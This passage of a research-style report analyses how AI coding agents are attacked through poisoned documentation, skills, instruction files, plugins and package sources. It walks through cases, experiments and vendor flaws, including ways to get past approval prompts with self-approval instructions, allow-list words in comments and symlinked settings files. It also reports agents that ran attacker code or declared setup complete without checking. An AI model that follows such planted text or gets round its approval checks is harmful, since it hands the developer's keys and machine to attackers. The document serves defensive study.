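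Phoenix also describes a part of Miasma that does use text. For tools that rely on instruction files, such as GitHub Copilot, the worm appends a plain-language order to the file. On the computer where the worm is already running, this resembles NVIDIA's test of Codex, in which a malicious library wrote the AGENTS.md file. The order matters more if the altered file reaches a second developer through a shared project, because the text alone might lead that developer's agent to run code. Finding the order in a file doesn't show whether any agent has run code because of it.

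Other malware changes the same files. Tenable, a security company, found that the worm Mini Shai-Hulud searches a developer's home folder for the configuration files of specific AI coding tools and rewrites them. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for Cursor, packaged inside a supposed coding challenge and built to fetch and run a program when someone opened the folder. Security engines missed it for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers. This is good evidence of real attackers at work, but the editor processes that file as configuration, so the attack doesn't depend on misleading a model.

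### Cases that fit neither side neatly

In one experiment, agents at real companies ran outsiders' code because of faulty documentation, though no attacker had written it. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code inside corporate networks* reports that researchers found company websites whose guides for AI agents named packages that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company came in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. An attacker who registered the same names would have got malware onto those machines. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes one of the researchers, Alon Hertz, who says that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth"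 and that the people supervising them don't question the documents either.

The software firm CodingEagles says in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that a malicious npm package used prompt injection to take over its coding agent and spread hidden code through at least eight of its projects. The firm links the package to a North Korean campaign. If that account is right, this was a completed attack and more serious than the function-color case. But it is the firm's own diagnosis, and a malicious package can also alter neighbouring projects with its own code, without hijacking an agent. An investigator would need a record of what the agent read and what it then changed to tell which explanation is correct.

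Attackers have also published malicious skills. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* says attackers already use skills to push agents into harmful actions. Levi analyzed one from ClawHub, a public collection of skills. Its instructions were in a text file for the agent to read, and the program behind them copied the user's files to the attacker's server. The attack also removed the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, so macOS wouldn't ask the user for permission to run the program. This skill was clearly meant to pass the sorting test, but that doesn't show how many agents followed it.

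| Case | Did an agent run code because of an attacker's text? |
|---|---|
| function-color, October 2026 | It tried to, and Forever says it blocked the installation |
| Nx, August 2025 | No; a corrupted package came first, and the attackers then used installed agents |
| SANDWORM_MODE | No; a package ran first and then tampered with AI tools |
| Miasma's start-up hooks and durabletask, June 2026 | No; the tools started the program directly |
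| Miasma's additions to instruction files | Not established |
| Cursor settings file described by Google Cloud | No; the editor processed it as configuration |
| Unregistered packages named in company guides | Agents ran harmless code because of honest but faulty text |
| CodingEagles, June 2026 | Yes, by the firm's own unchecked account |
| ClawHub skill | Designed to make agents do so; victims not established |

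### Why confirmed cases may be too few

An agent acts as the user, so if it installs a malicious package, the computer's records may show an ordinary install command run from the user's account, as if the user had typed it. To prove that a document was responsible, an investigator needs the agent's session log and the document's text as it stood at the time. If the text was on a web page, the attacker may have edited it since. If it is still on the machine, it is in a plain text file of a kind found in thousands of projects, and security software that looks for malicious programs is unlikely to flag it. The investigator may well find the bad package, remove it and record the incident as a package attack.

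Forever caught its case partly by luck, because the campaign behind function-color was discovered only after about two years. With a new package, the same instructions might not have raised an alert, and nobody would have looked for the file.

None of this shows that such attacks are common. The small number of confirmed cases could also mean that they are rare. Forever's exposure figures measure only opportunities for an attack. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier dans vos téléchargements* adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. Forever's report describes only one planted file among all those customers. The company's monitoring could have missed others, but it also has a strong incentive to publicise any it finds.

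Attackers may also have had little need for poisoned documentation so far. Anyone who can publish a package or push a commit to a popular project can use install-time code or a start-up hook, and neither depends on a model following the attacker's instructions.

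## Why does the agent follow the text, and how does text become running code?

A sentence in a README can do damage only if the model treats it as guidance and the agent can act on it. The agent usually can, because the developer runs it under their own account.

### Why the model goes along

A developer who asks for a working installation wants the agent to follow the README, so an attacker only has to add a step that looks like part of the installation, without overriding the developer's request.

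Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes a July 2026 test by Khlaaf and Milanov of the AI Now Institute in which the user asks Claude Code or Codex to check an open-source library for security flaws. The library's README describes a script in the same repository as a normal part of the project's security checks. The script appears to start familiar checking tools, but it also starts a hidden malicious program, and a decoy source file makes that program look harmless. The agent runs the script because the user asked for security checks and the README describes the script as part of them.

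The victim in this test had chosen a mode in which the agent runs a command without asking the user when an automatic check rates it safe. The attacker's story therefore had to work on both the model that proposed the command and the check. It did, because the check, like the model, relied on how routine the script looked.

An attacker can even leave out the instruction. Language models tend to repeat patterns in their input, and manuals include code examples for readers to copy. If an example contains a malicious line, the agent may copy that line into its own code and then run it. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find none in the document.

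### The PoisonedSkills experiment

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (April 2026) tested this idea with a framework called PoisonedSkills. The researchers wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 expand the set to 1,070. Each skill hid harmful code in a code example or configuration template, disguised as something like a usage report or compliance check. The skills covered 15 kinds of attack, from stealing passwords to mining cryptocurrency, and nearly half tampered with the supply of software packages.

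The researchers tested every skill on eight combinations of harness and model, each time with a routine request to process a file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the outcomes, and two experts checked a tenth of its decisions. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they reran it at least three times and most of the reruns confirmed the result.

| Harness and model | Agent wrote or ran the malicious code | Agent ran it | Run failed for technical reasons |
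|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

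The attack's advantage over explicit malicious instructions is much smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper reports that the attack succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, while explicit instructions succeeded in none under strong defences. But that range includes runs in which the agent wrote the malicious code without running it. The code ran in 2.3% to 27.1% of cases. The researchers also tried the explicit instructions only on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, where the hidden examples ran in 25 of 1,070 cases and the explicit instructions in none. That is still a real difference, but the explicit instructions were crude, and the researchers accept that better-written ones might narrow the gap.

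They also assumed that the agent had already found and loaded the poisoned skill. A real attacker would have to make that happen first, which may be hard when an agent has hundreds of skills to choose from. The figure for Codex, however, is probably too low, because the researchers counted runs that crashed or timed out as failed attacks, and most Codex runs crashed or timed out. Codex wrote or ran the malicious code in about 30% of the runs that finished.

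Most of the attacks that worked resembled ordinary project work. Of the 25 skills whose code Sonnet ran in Claude Code, 18 changed configuration files or package sources. Sonnet and GLM ran none of the reverse shells there. Only one skill's code ran with all three models in Claude Code. It was a nine-line script that added the attacker's package index to the settings of Python's package installer, which all three models treated as routine preparation.

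In another case, Sonnet changed the settings of the package manager Conda, as the skill's example suggested. GLM stopped and reported that the skill set up Conda but didn't process PDF files, which was its stated purpose. GLM also reported that it didn't have permission to read the input file, so the mismatch may not be why it stopped.

The harness also made a large difference. GLM ran the malicious code about eleven times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code. OpenHands is an open-source agent that, in this test, relied on the model to refuse harmful requests. Sonnet's overall rate of running the code also rose, from 2.3% in Claude Code to 10.7% in OpenHands. The researchers conclude that the harness matters little for a well-trained model, because only five of the skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But Sonnet's rate most likely rose because it wrote the malicious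 code in both harnesses and Claude Code often kept that code from running. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so the experiment can't show which protection made the difference.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

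This could happen because the compiler had ambient authority, so it never had to specify whose permission it was using to access a file. A coding agent is in the same position when it works under the developer's account. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agent inherits the developer's privileges while loading content the developer didn't write. When the agent runs a command, the operating system checks whether the developer's account may run it, but can't determine whether the command originated with the developer or with documentation written by a stranger.

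At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack by someone with almost no rights. According to eSecurity Planet, they attacked Claude Code as it ran in an automated workflow in Anthropic's own GitHub repository. They did this through an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report or suggestion. Anyone can usually file an issue on a public project, but members of the public can't run commands in the project's workflow or read its keys. The agent could do both, and by steering it through the text of the issue, the researchers were able to run code, read arbitrary files and steal credentials for GitHub and for Anthropic's service. Anthropic issued several patches while the researchers were still reporting the problem.

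### What eight agents let through in 2025

Lee and colleagues recorded which sources their eight agents loaded in September 2025. They withheld the products' names, and the vendors have had a year to change the products, so the counts describe only how the agents behaved then.

Besides instruction files, all eight agents automatically added the descriptions of any connected MCP tools to the prompt. Three also added the contents of the file the user was viewing. Three agents, including one of those, always added a list of the project's file names, so an attacker's message in a file name could reach the prompt even if nobody had opened the file. Seven agents had built-in tools that could bring in web content, though the user could see this happening.

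Loading the text does less harm if the harness asks the user before running a command. Most of the agents did this by default, but Lee and colleagues found ways around it. One agent did not ask by default. Another let the model decide whether its own command needed approval, so the attacker's text could include an instruction to mark the command as not needing it. A third kept its approval setting in a project file that the agent could edit. A fourth approved any command line that contained a word from its allow-list, even in a comment that the computer would ignore.

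Editor extensions weakened the approval step further. One agent let extension makers decide whether their tools needed the user's permission, and seven of the ten most-installed extensions that offered such tools didn't require it.

By the time of the paper, vendors had fixed two of the 15 flaws that Lee and colleagues list. They rejected some other reports as intended behaviour, mostly arguing that the user starts the chain by asking the agent to read something. Lee and colleagues reply that developers ordinarily search the web and download repositories. That seems right, since reading unfamiliar material is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

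### Commands, packages and the project's own code

Text becomes running code most directly when the model proposes a shell command and the harness runs it. In 0DIN's attack, for example, Claude Code ran the initialisation command named in an error message. If the command installs a package, the code comes from a package index.

A test or a build is a less obvious route, because the command itself can be harmless. Developers want agents to run a project's tests, and the instruction looks the same in a legitimate README as in a poisoned one. But running the tests executes whatever code the project's contributors have put in them. An approval prompt that shows only the name of a familiar command doesn't help much, because the user who approves it usually hasn't read the tests.

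Git, the tool that most developers use to track changes, has its own hooks, such as a script that runs when someone saves a set of changes. Hyrax (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-26268, in which a hook planted by an attacker ran when the agent used a Git command. The agent did not need to read or mention the hook.

### Settings that the editor acts on later

The agent can cause code to run without running a command itself by editing certain settings in a project folder. These settings name a program to start automatically, as with Miasma's start-up hooks.

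The weakness is older than coding agents. In February 2026, the security company OX Security described a flaw in Code Runner, an add-on for Microsoft's editor VS Code with more than 37 million downloads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* explains that an attacker can run code by persuading a developer to change a settings file. With a coding agent, the attacker can try to get the agent to make the change instead, and the developer may never see it.

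CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), a flaw in Cursor that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in August 2025, meant that an agent could trigger a command just by creating a file. Cursor reads a project file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. It asked the user before the agent edited an existing file of this kind, but not before the agent created one. If a project had no such file, poisoned text could get the agent to write it, and Cursor would then run the command inside. Cursor's maker fixed the flaw in an update. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in one of their agents, which could overwrite an existing list of servers without approval.

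In December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools under the name IDEsaster. In many of them, text from outside steers the model into using a permitted tool to change a file, and a long-standing feature of the editor then acts on the change. For example, a setting may tell the editor which program to use for checking code, and the agent can be made to change it so that the editor runs the attacker's program. The editors' designers had assumed that the person at the keyboard chose these settings. Because many AI coding tools build on the same few editors, a feature that is unsafe in one product is often unsafe in others. The general remedy is for the harness to refuse the agent's changes to settings that can start programs, or to ask the user about them separately.

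That remedy works only if the harness checks which file the agent is actually changing. In July 2026 the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, a weakness in six coding tools. A malicious project contains a symbolic link, a pointer to a file elsewhere on the computer, disguised as an ordinary settings file. When the agent follows the README's instruction to add a line to the settings file, the line goes into a sensitive file instead, such as the list of keys that allow login to the machine or the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

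According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), the reasoning from Claude Code's model correctly identified the file as a terminal configuration file, but the approval prompt named only the harmless file. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before showing the user any buttons.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged it but not fixed it when Wiz published. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. It also said it had added a warning about symbolic links before Wiz's report. Wiz has the stronger case on the behaviour before that warning, since a developer's approval to change one file doesn't cover a different file. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that Wiz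 advises vendors to work out where a link leads before they ask for approval, and to flag any change outside the project.

Settings inside the project can be dangerous too. In one PoisonedSkills case, Codex was running in a mode that doesn't stop for approval, and it wrote files that redirected package installers to an attacker's index. Codex's sandbox allowed this because such files are a normal part of a project. The files remain after the session ends and affect whatever the developer installs next.

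### Plugins that change after review

Plugins, which add functions to a coding agent, can bring in an attacker's code without the model following any text. Marketplaces try to prevent this by reviewing one version of a plugin and pinning it. The pin is a hash, a string that identifies one snapshot of the plugin's files. An agent that enforces the pin should install only the reviewed snapshot, whatever the plugin's owner does later.

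*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how researchers at Air Security got around this in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version but never checked which version they received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up versions to supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

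The fix is for the agent to compare the version on disk with the pinned version after fetching the plugin, and to stop if they differ. The agent has to make this check itself because the marketplace can't inspect what arrives on the developer's computer.

Air calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. The attacker must still control the repository of a plugin the victim uses, either by publishing it or by taking it over. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that a plugin already on the victim's machine changes only when the marketplace moves the pin to a new version.

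The site hosting the plugin must also allow the kind of version name that causes the ambiguity. GitHub blocks such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow them. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub pointed to this block in its reply, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

By mid-September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes and Microsoft had not. Google won't fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Air sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected. Air also claims to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because Noma had reported ContextCrush seven months earlier.

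### What the attacker needs

Many editors ask whether the developer trusts a project folder, and some attacks work only after the developer has said yes. Vendors often treat that decision as the user's responsibility, and some reject reports of these attacks.

In an attack Forever Security reported in 2026, the agent follows a project's README and offers the developer a link to a page inside the project. If the developer clicks it, the page can read files anywhere on the disk. The attack worked in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because of the prompt that asks users to trust a folder. Anthropic did accept a report that Noma filed a day after Forever's. Forever's Gal Weizman argued that an agent is unusable in an untrusted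 folder, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

Some tools skip the trust prompt. PoisonedSkills reports that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran without a person present. A settings file in the project could then approve commands in advance. If developers and tools trust nearly every folder, the trust prompt stops very few attacks.

Poisoned documentation can put harmful code on the developer's machine only if every condition in the table holds. Each condition has a defence that would remove it if the defence worked perfectly.

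| Condition | Defence that would remove it |
|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the agent | Documentation only from approved sources, in reviewed versions that can't change unnoticed |
| The agent treats the project as trusted | No automatic trust; unfamiliar projects open with commands and project settings disabled |
| The model accepts the text as part of the task | Training and warnings that make the model more sceptical |
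| The harness acts without an informed refusal from the user | Approval prompts that show the real file and everything a command will run |
| The agent has the right to take the action | Permissions limited to the task, the approach behind CapScope |
| An installer, test, editor or plugin loader runs the attacker's code | Checks on packages and plugins before they run, and no agent access to settings that start programs |
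| The code can reach something valuable | A sandbox with no access to the developer's keys and a restricted network |

Related attacks don't need all of these conditions. A swapped plugin or a corrupted package doesn't need the model to accept any text. Theft through the agent's own tools, as in PromptArmor's test of Antigravity, doesn't require the attacker to supply a program.

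## What happens when documentation tells the agent which package to install?

Most setup guides already contain a command that downloads other people's code. An attacker who can edit the guide can change what that command downloads by altering a package name, web address or version number, and so may not need to add an instruction to run a program. The edited file contains no malicious code and no text aimed at an AI.

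### Why installing can run a stranger's code

A package is a bundle of code that someone has published for others to use. An installer, such as Python's pip, downloads the package and puts it in place. Some packages also need preparation on the user's machine, so package formats let the author include a script, called install-time code, that the installer runs. The author can put anything in this script, and it runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation. One contributor to a Python forum thread, *Addressing dependency version confusion exploit chain*, wrote that pip "by design downloads and runs arbitrary code from the internet".

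The contributor was describing packages that pip builds from source. Python packages also come ready-built, and pip only unpacks those, so malicious code in one doesn't run until a program imports (loads) the package. With an agent, that may happen within seconds, because agents commonly check an installation by running the program.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, by Aadesh Bagmar and Pushkar Saraf (July 2026), gives three conditions for a safe install. The package must come from a trusted index, its name must be the one the developer intended, and its version must have no known, unpatched security flaw. A project can list the exact files it expects, but nothing in the usual install process compares the name, source or version with what the developer meant to install.

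### Misspelled and misleading names

Typosquatting means publishing a malicious package under a name that people are likely to type by mistake. In a 2016 thesis cited by Bagmar and Saraf, Tschacher counted 45,334 installations of such packages in two weeks across the Python, JavaScript and Ruby indexes. Besides misspellings, *AgentGuard* (2026) lists misleading names that change the word order, such as nmap-python for python-nmap, and names with a similar meaning.

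An attacker can write the wrong package name into a README, so nobody has to mistype anything. Attackers can also register names that language models tend to invent. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that a malicious skill can steer which packages an agent chooses, much as the poisoned guides did in the Context Hub test. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used a well-known package without naming it in the documentation. Every model worked out the right name in every run, so invented names weren't the problem there.

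### Dependency confusion, with version numbers

In dependency confusion, the package name is correct but the package comes from the wrong package index. This can happen when an installer uses more than one index, which is common in companies that keep their own packages on a private one. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change Python's packaging rules, explains that each index has its own set of names, but pip pools the files from all of them and picks the best match, whichever index it came from. The best match is usually the file with the highest version number.

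In Bagmar and Saraf's test with the altered testing tool, for example, the README's install command uses pip's `--extra-index-url` option to add the second index, which holds the private package httpclient. The same command installs the testing tool, pytest. Suppose the newest genuine pytest on PyPI is 9.0.0, and the attacker's copy on the second index is labelled 99.0.0.

1. pip looks for httpclient on both indexes, finds it only on the second, and takes it from there.
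2. pip looks for pytest on both and finds 9.0.0 on PyPI and 99.0.0 on the second index.
3. The README doesn't specify a version, so either would do, and pip chooses the higher number.
4. The attacker's copy goes onto the developer's machine, although the developer needed the second index only for httpclient.

A version number is only a label that the publisher chooses, so the attacker can always pick a higher one.

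The attack became known in the opposite form, with the malicious copy on the public index. Alex Birsan uploaded packages to public indexes under the names of companies' internal packages and got code to run inside their networks (Willison, 2021, *10th February 2021*). Companies paid him more than $130,000 in rewards for reporting it. NVD's *CVE-2018-20225* lists pip's behaviour as a vulnerability but marks the entry as disputed, because pip is meant to work this way and users are responsible for using the option safely.

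uv, a newer Python installer made by the company Astral, follows a different rule. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, it searches the indexes in order and stops at the first one that has the package. Any extra index comes before PyPI. Sarahan (2024), in *PEP 766*, calls pip's rule "version priority" and uv's "index priority". The table compares them under uv's default settings, using invented version numbers.

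| Genuine package | Attacker's copy | pip installs | uv installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytest 9.0.0 on PyPI | pytest 99.0.0 on the extra index | The attacker's | The attacker's |
| pytest 9.0.0 on PyPI | pytest 8.9.0 on the extra index | The genuine one | The attacker's |
| Internal package 1.4.0 on the company's extra index | Same name, 99.0.0, on PyPI | The attacker's | The genuine one |

uv's rule stops Birsan's attack, but it makes things easier for an attacker who can add an index to a README, because the copy no longer needs a suspiciously high number. This complicates Bagmar and Saraf's explanation. They attribute the result to pip's rule, yet they had told the agents to set up the project with uv. If an agent used uv for the installation as well, the attacker's copy won because of its position, and 99.0.0 was an unnecessary clue.

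Stufft's proposal would have made installers stop with an error when two indexes offered packages with the same name without declaring that they belonged together. Python's packaging community accepted it provisionally, then rejected it in 2026 after three years because nobody had met the conditions for final acceptance. These included working versions in both PyPI and pip. Developers can still protect their own projects by tying each package to one index, which uv supports, or by listing the hashes of the files they expect. These settings offer less protection in a stranger's project, because an attacker may have written them.

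### Two precedents, neither caused by a poisoned README

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, was the victim of dependency confusion in December 2022. Its nightly builds, which are test versions, needed a package named torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own index. Nobody had claimed that name on PyPI, and someone uploaded a malicious package under it. Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. PyTorch found a program in it that collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out through DNS queries.

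Bagmar and Saraf write that the package stole data from anyone who ran the standard install. But according to PyTorch, the program inside it ran only when other code imported the triton package, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* notes that this claim is unverified and advises replacing any exposed keys.

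Bagmar and Saraf also cite the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, because the attacker used a pull request labelled as a README change. But the attack didn't require anyone to read the documentation. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, explains that an automated workflow inserted the name of the attacker's branch into a shell command, which let the attacker tamper with stored build files. The project's own release process then built a cryptocurrency miner into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker used an old access token that the project had never revoked to publish two more versions.

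Ultralytics is more useful as a counterexample to the three conditions. Version 8.3.41 was malicious, yet all three conditions appeared to hold for anyone who installed it on its first day. They used the right name and a trusted index, and nobody had yet reported a flaw in that version.

### What Bagmar and Saraf tested

Bagmar and Saraf built small, working Python projects for twelve scenarios, each with a trap in its ordinary setup files. They asked an agent to read the files, create an isolated Python environment, install everything and check that the main module loaded. The request didn't mention security, and nobody could answer questions during the run.

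They tested nine pairings of harness and model in June 2026:

- Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5
- Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6
- Codex with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini
- Cursor on its automatic setting, which chooses a model for each request

In five scenarios, each pairing was tested on ten packages, with three runs per package, for 30 runs per scenario. The other scenarios repeated a single project ten times per pairing. Including a second version of one scenario, there were 230 runs per pairing and 2,070 overall. Bagmar's contact address is at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI, but the results don't consistently favour that tool.

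A run counted as "caught" only if the agent avoided the trap or warned about it before installing. A later warning counted as a failure. Bagmar and Saraf mostly scored the runs by checking which packages were in the environment at the end and where they had come from. For the misspelled names, they counted the install command itself, because nobody had registered those names and so nothing could be installed. In the tests with an untrusted index, the planted package was a harmless program that saved the names of environment variables, but not their values, to the same machine.

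### What the agents caught

The table adds up the published results for all nine pairings. "Reliable" means a pairing caught the trap in at least 90% of its runs.

| Class | Trap | Runs caught | Reliable pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Plain misspelling in the README or package list | 538 of 540 | 9 of 9 |
| Name | Plausible variant, such as azurecore for azure-core | 217 of 270 | 5 of 9 |
| Name | Misspelling with an innocent-sounding explanation | 234 of 270 | 6 of 9 |
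| Name | README and package list disagree | 90 of 90 | 9 of 9 |
| Name | 377 misspellings in one file | 44 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
| Source | Dependency confusion through an extra index | 55 of 90 | 5 of 9 |
| Source | Untrusted index on the same machine | 17 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Source | Untrusted index on the public web | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
| Source | Extra index hidden in the package list | 25 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
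| Settings | Build file redirects the installer | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
| Version | Old version with a known flaw | 0 of 270 | 0 of 9 |
| Output | Error message suggests a package | 90 of 90 | 9 of 9 |

The agents were good at spotting wrong names. Across the four scenarios that each used ten packages, they tried to install the attacker's package in 91 of 1,080 runs. Almost all of these failures involved a plausible variant or a misspelling with an explanation. Cursor accounted for 46 of the 91, but it chooses the model itself, so we can't tell which model was responsible. In more than half of the runs using the file with 377 misspellings, the agent missed them, which is odd because so many errors ought to have made it suspicious.

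Real attackers may do somewhat better than this, because they would register the misspelled name. An agent that looked up one of the test names on PyPI would have found nothing, and that alone could have made it stop. Bagmar and Saraf recognise this problem in a smaller test with Cargo, Rust's package manager, where two of three models corrected a misspelling only because the package didn't exist and the build failed.

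The agents did much worse with untrusted sources, although Bagmar and Saraf's summary that they missed these sources "almost everywhere" is too strong. Every pairing of a model with Claude Code or Copilot CLI caught the dependency confusion in all ten runs. Some of these catches may have been luck, because agents sometimes split the README's command into several steps to avoid version conflicts, which could also prevent the attacker's pytest from being installed. The summary is accurate for the index on the same machine and the hidden index, which only Claude Code with Opus caught reliably.

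Bagmar and Saraf suspect that training data explains the difference, which is a reasonable guess. Security advisories are full of misspelled package names, while extra indexes appear in thousands of legitimate projects and are rarely malicious.

Opus was unusually thorough in the successful runs. It downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that it collected environment variables. In a run that failed, Sonnet never opened the package and reported that the setup was complete. Opus's method depends on the harmful code being in the package and easy to recognise. A package that fetched its harmful code later might have passed the same inspection.

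Every pairing refused to install the package that an error message suggested. In 0DIN's attack, Claude Code did run a command from an error message, but 0DIN's setup notes listed the same command. In this test, neither the README nor the package list mentioned the suggested package. The project also already contained a module with a matching name, so there was no reason to install anything. The agents compared the message with the rest of the project and found that it didn't fit. An attacker who controls both the message and the README can name the same package in both.

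Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the tests on npm and Cargo with three pairings of model and coding agent, and found the same weakness with package sources. Their figures don't fully support their claim that the result "mirrors Python exactly". Opus in Claude Code had refused every time to use a Python index hosted on the same machine, but with the npm equivalent it installed the package and warned only after the install-time code had run.

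The study had no human participants, so it can't show that agents are worse at this than developers. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge this and expect that people often miss a bad source or an outdated version too. Repeating one project ten times shows only how consistently an agent handles that project, and a different package or web address might give another result. Because providers update their models without changing the names, the figures describe the agents as they were in June 2026.

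### Changing only the harness

Opus caught the untrusted index on the same machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code. To test whether the model alone was responsible, Bagmar and Saraf gave the same project to Opus in Copilot CLI, where it caught the index in 9 of 30 runs. If the harness had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 9,000 such comparisons.

The result went the other way when the untrusted index was on the public web. Sonnet caught it in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and in 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. The harness with the better result also changed with the type of trap:

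| Model and trap | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, index on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, index on the public web | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, build file redirects the installer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, plausible variants and explained misspellings | 37 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

This is good evidence that a model's safety record in one harness doesn't carry over to another. A company that tests a model in Claude Code can't assume the results apply when it uses the model in Copilot CLI.

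The reasons for the differences are less certain. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's success with Opus to its approval step, which they say lets the model act on its doubts before a command runs. But the runs were non-interactive, and they don't explain how approval worked with nobody there to give it. They credit Copilot CLI's success to security guidance in its system prompt, which would make a disposable web address look suspicious but an address on the developer's own machine look like a normal test server. This explanation fits the results better. On package names, they observed that Sonnet in Claude Code ran the README's install line as written, while in Copilot CLI it first rewrote the package list, which may have made it look at each name.

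As with PoisonedSkills, switching the harness changed several things at once, including the system prompt and the tools. To show that the approval step caused the difference, someone would have to turn it on and off within one harness.

### When a warning comes too late

In 68 of the 91 failures with wrong names, the agent corrected or flagged the name after trying to install it. That is too late if the package runs code during installation. The code may already have copied the developer's keys, and uninstalling the package doesn't undo that. The developer has to replace the keys and check what else the code changed.

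The 68 late warnings may also overstate how well agents detect a bad package. The test names weren't registered, so the install command would have failed, and the failure may have prompted the agent to look again. If an attacker had registered the name, the installation would have succeeded and the agent might have noticed nothing.

A warning right after installation could still help if the malicious code runs only on import. In this study, such a warning usually had little chance of helping, because the request told the agent to import the main module as a check.

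A warning after installation is more useful when the package is an old version with a known flaw. Such a package contains no code from the attacker, and the flaw does no harm until the developer's program uses the faulty part in a way that someone can exploit, so the developer has time to upgrade. After installing the package, Opus named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. In the other seven pairings of tool and model, the model never mentioned it.

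The score of 0 out of 270 looks worse than it is. Installing an old version doesn't run an attacker's code by itself, because the attacker still needs a way to reach the flaw. Old versions are also common in honest projects. Bagmar and Saraf estimate from GitHub searches that about 155,000 Python repositories specify a vulnerable version of one of 20 packages. An agent that refused to install any of these versions would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

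An installer's warning can help only if the agent relays it. npm checks for known flaws after each installation and reports them, while pip and Cargo don't. In a separate test with 20 vulnerable packages, Opus relayed npm's warning all 20 times and GPT-5.5 only once. With pip and Cargo, neither model mentioned a flaw.

### Security prompts

The models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it during setup. In one test, Sonnet installed the package from the untrusted index in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet identified the problem all ten times.

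Bagmar and Saraf therefore tried adding a security instruction to the original request. They tested three wordings on the three Codex models, with five runs per model.

| Instruction | Caught the hidden index | Caught the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
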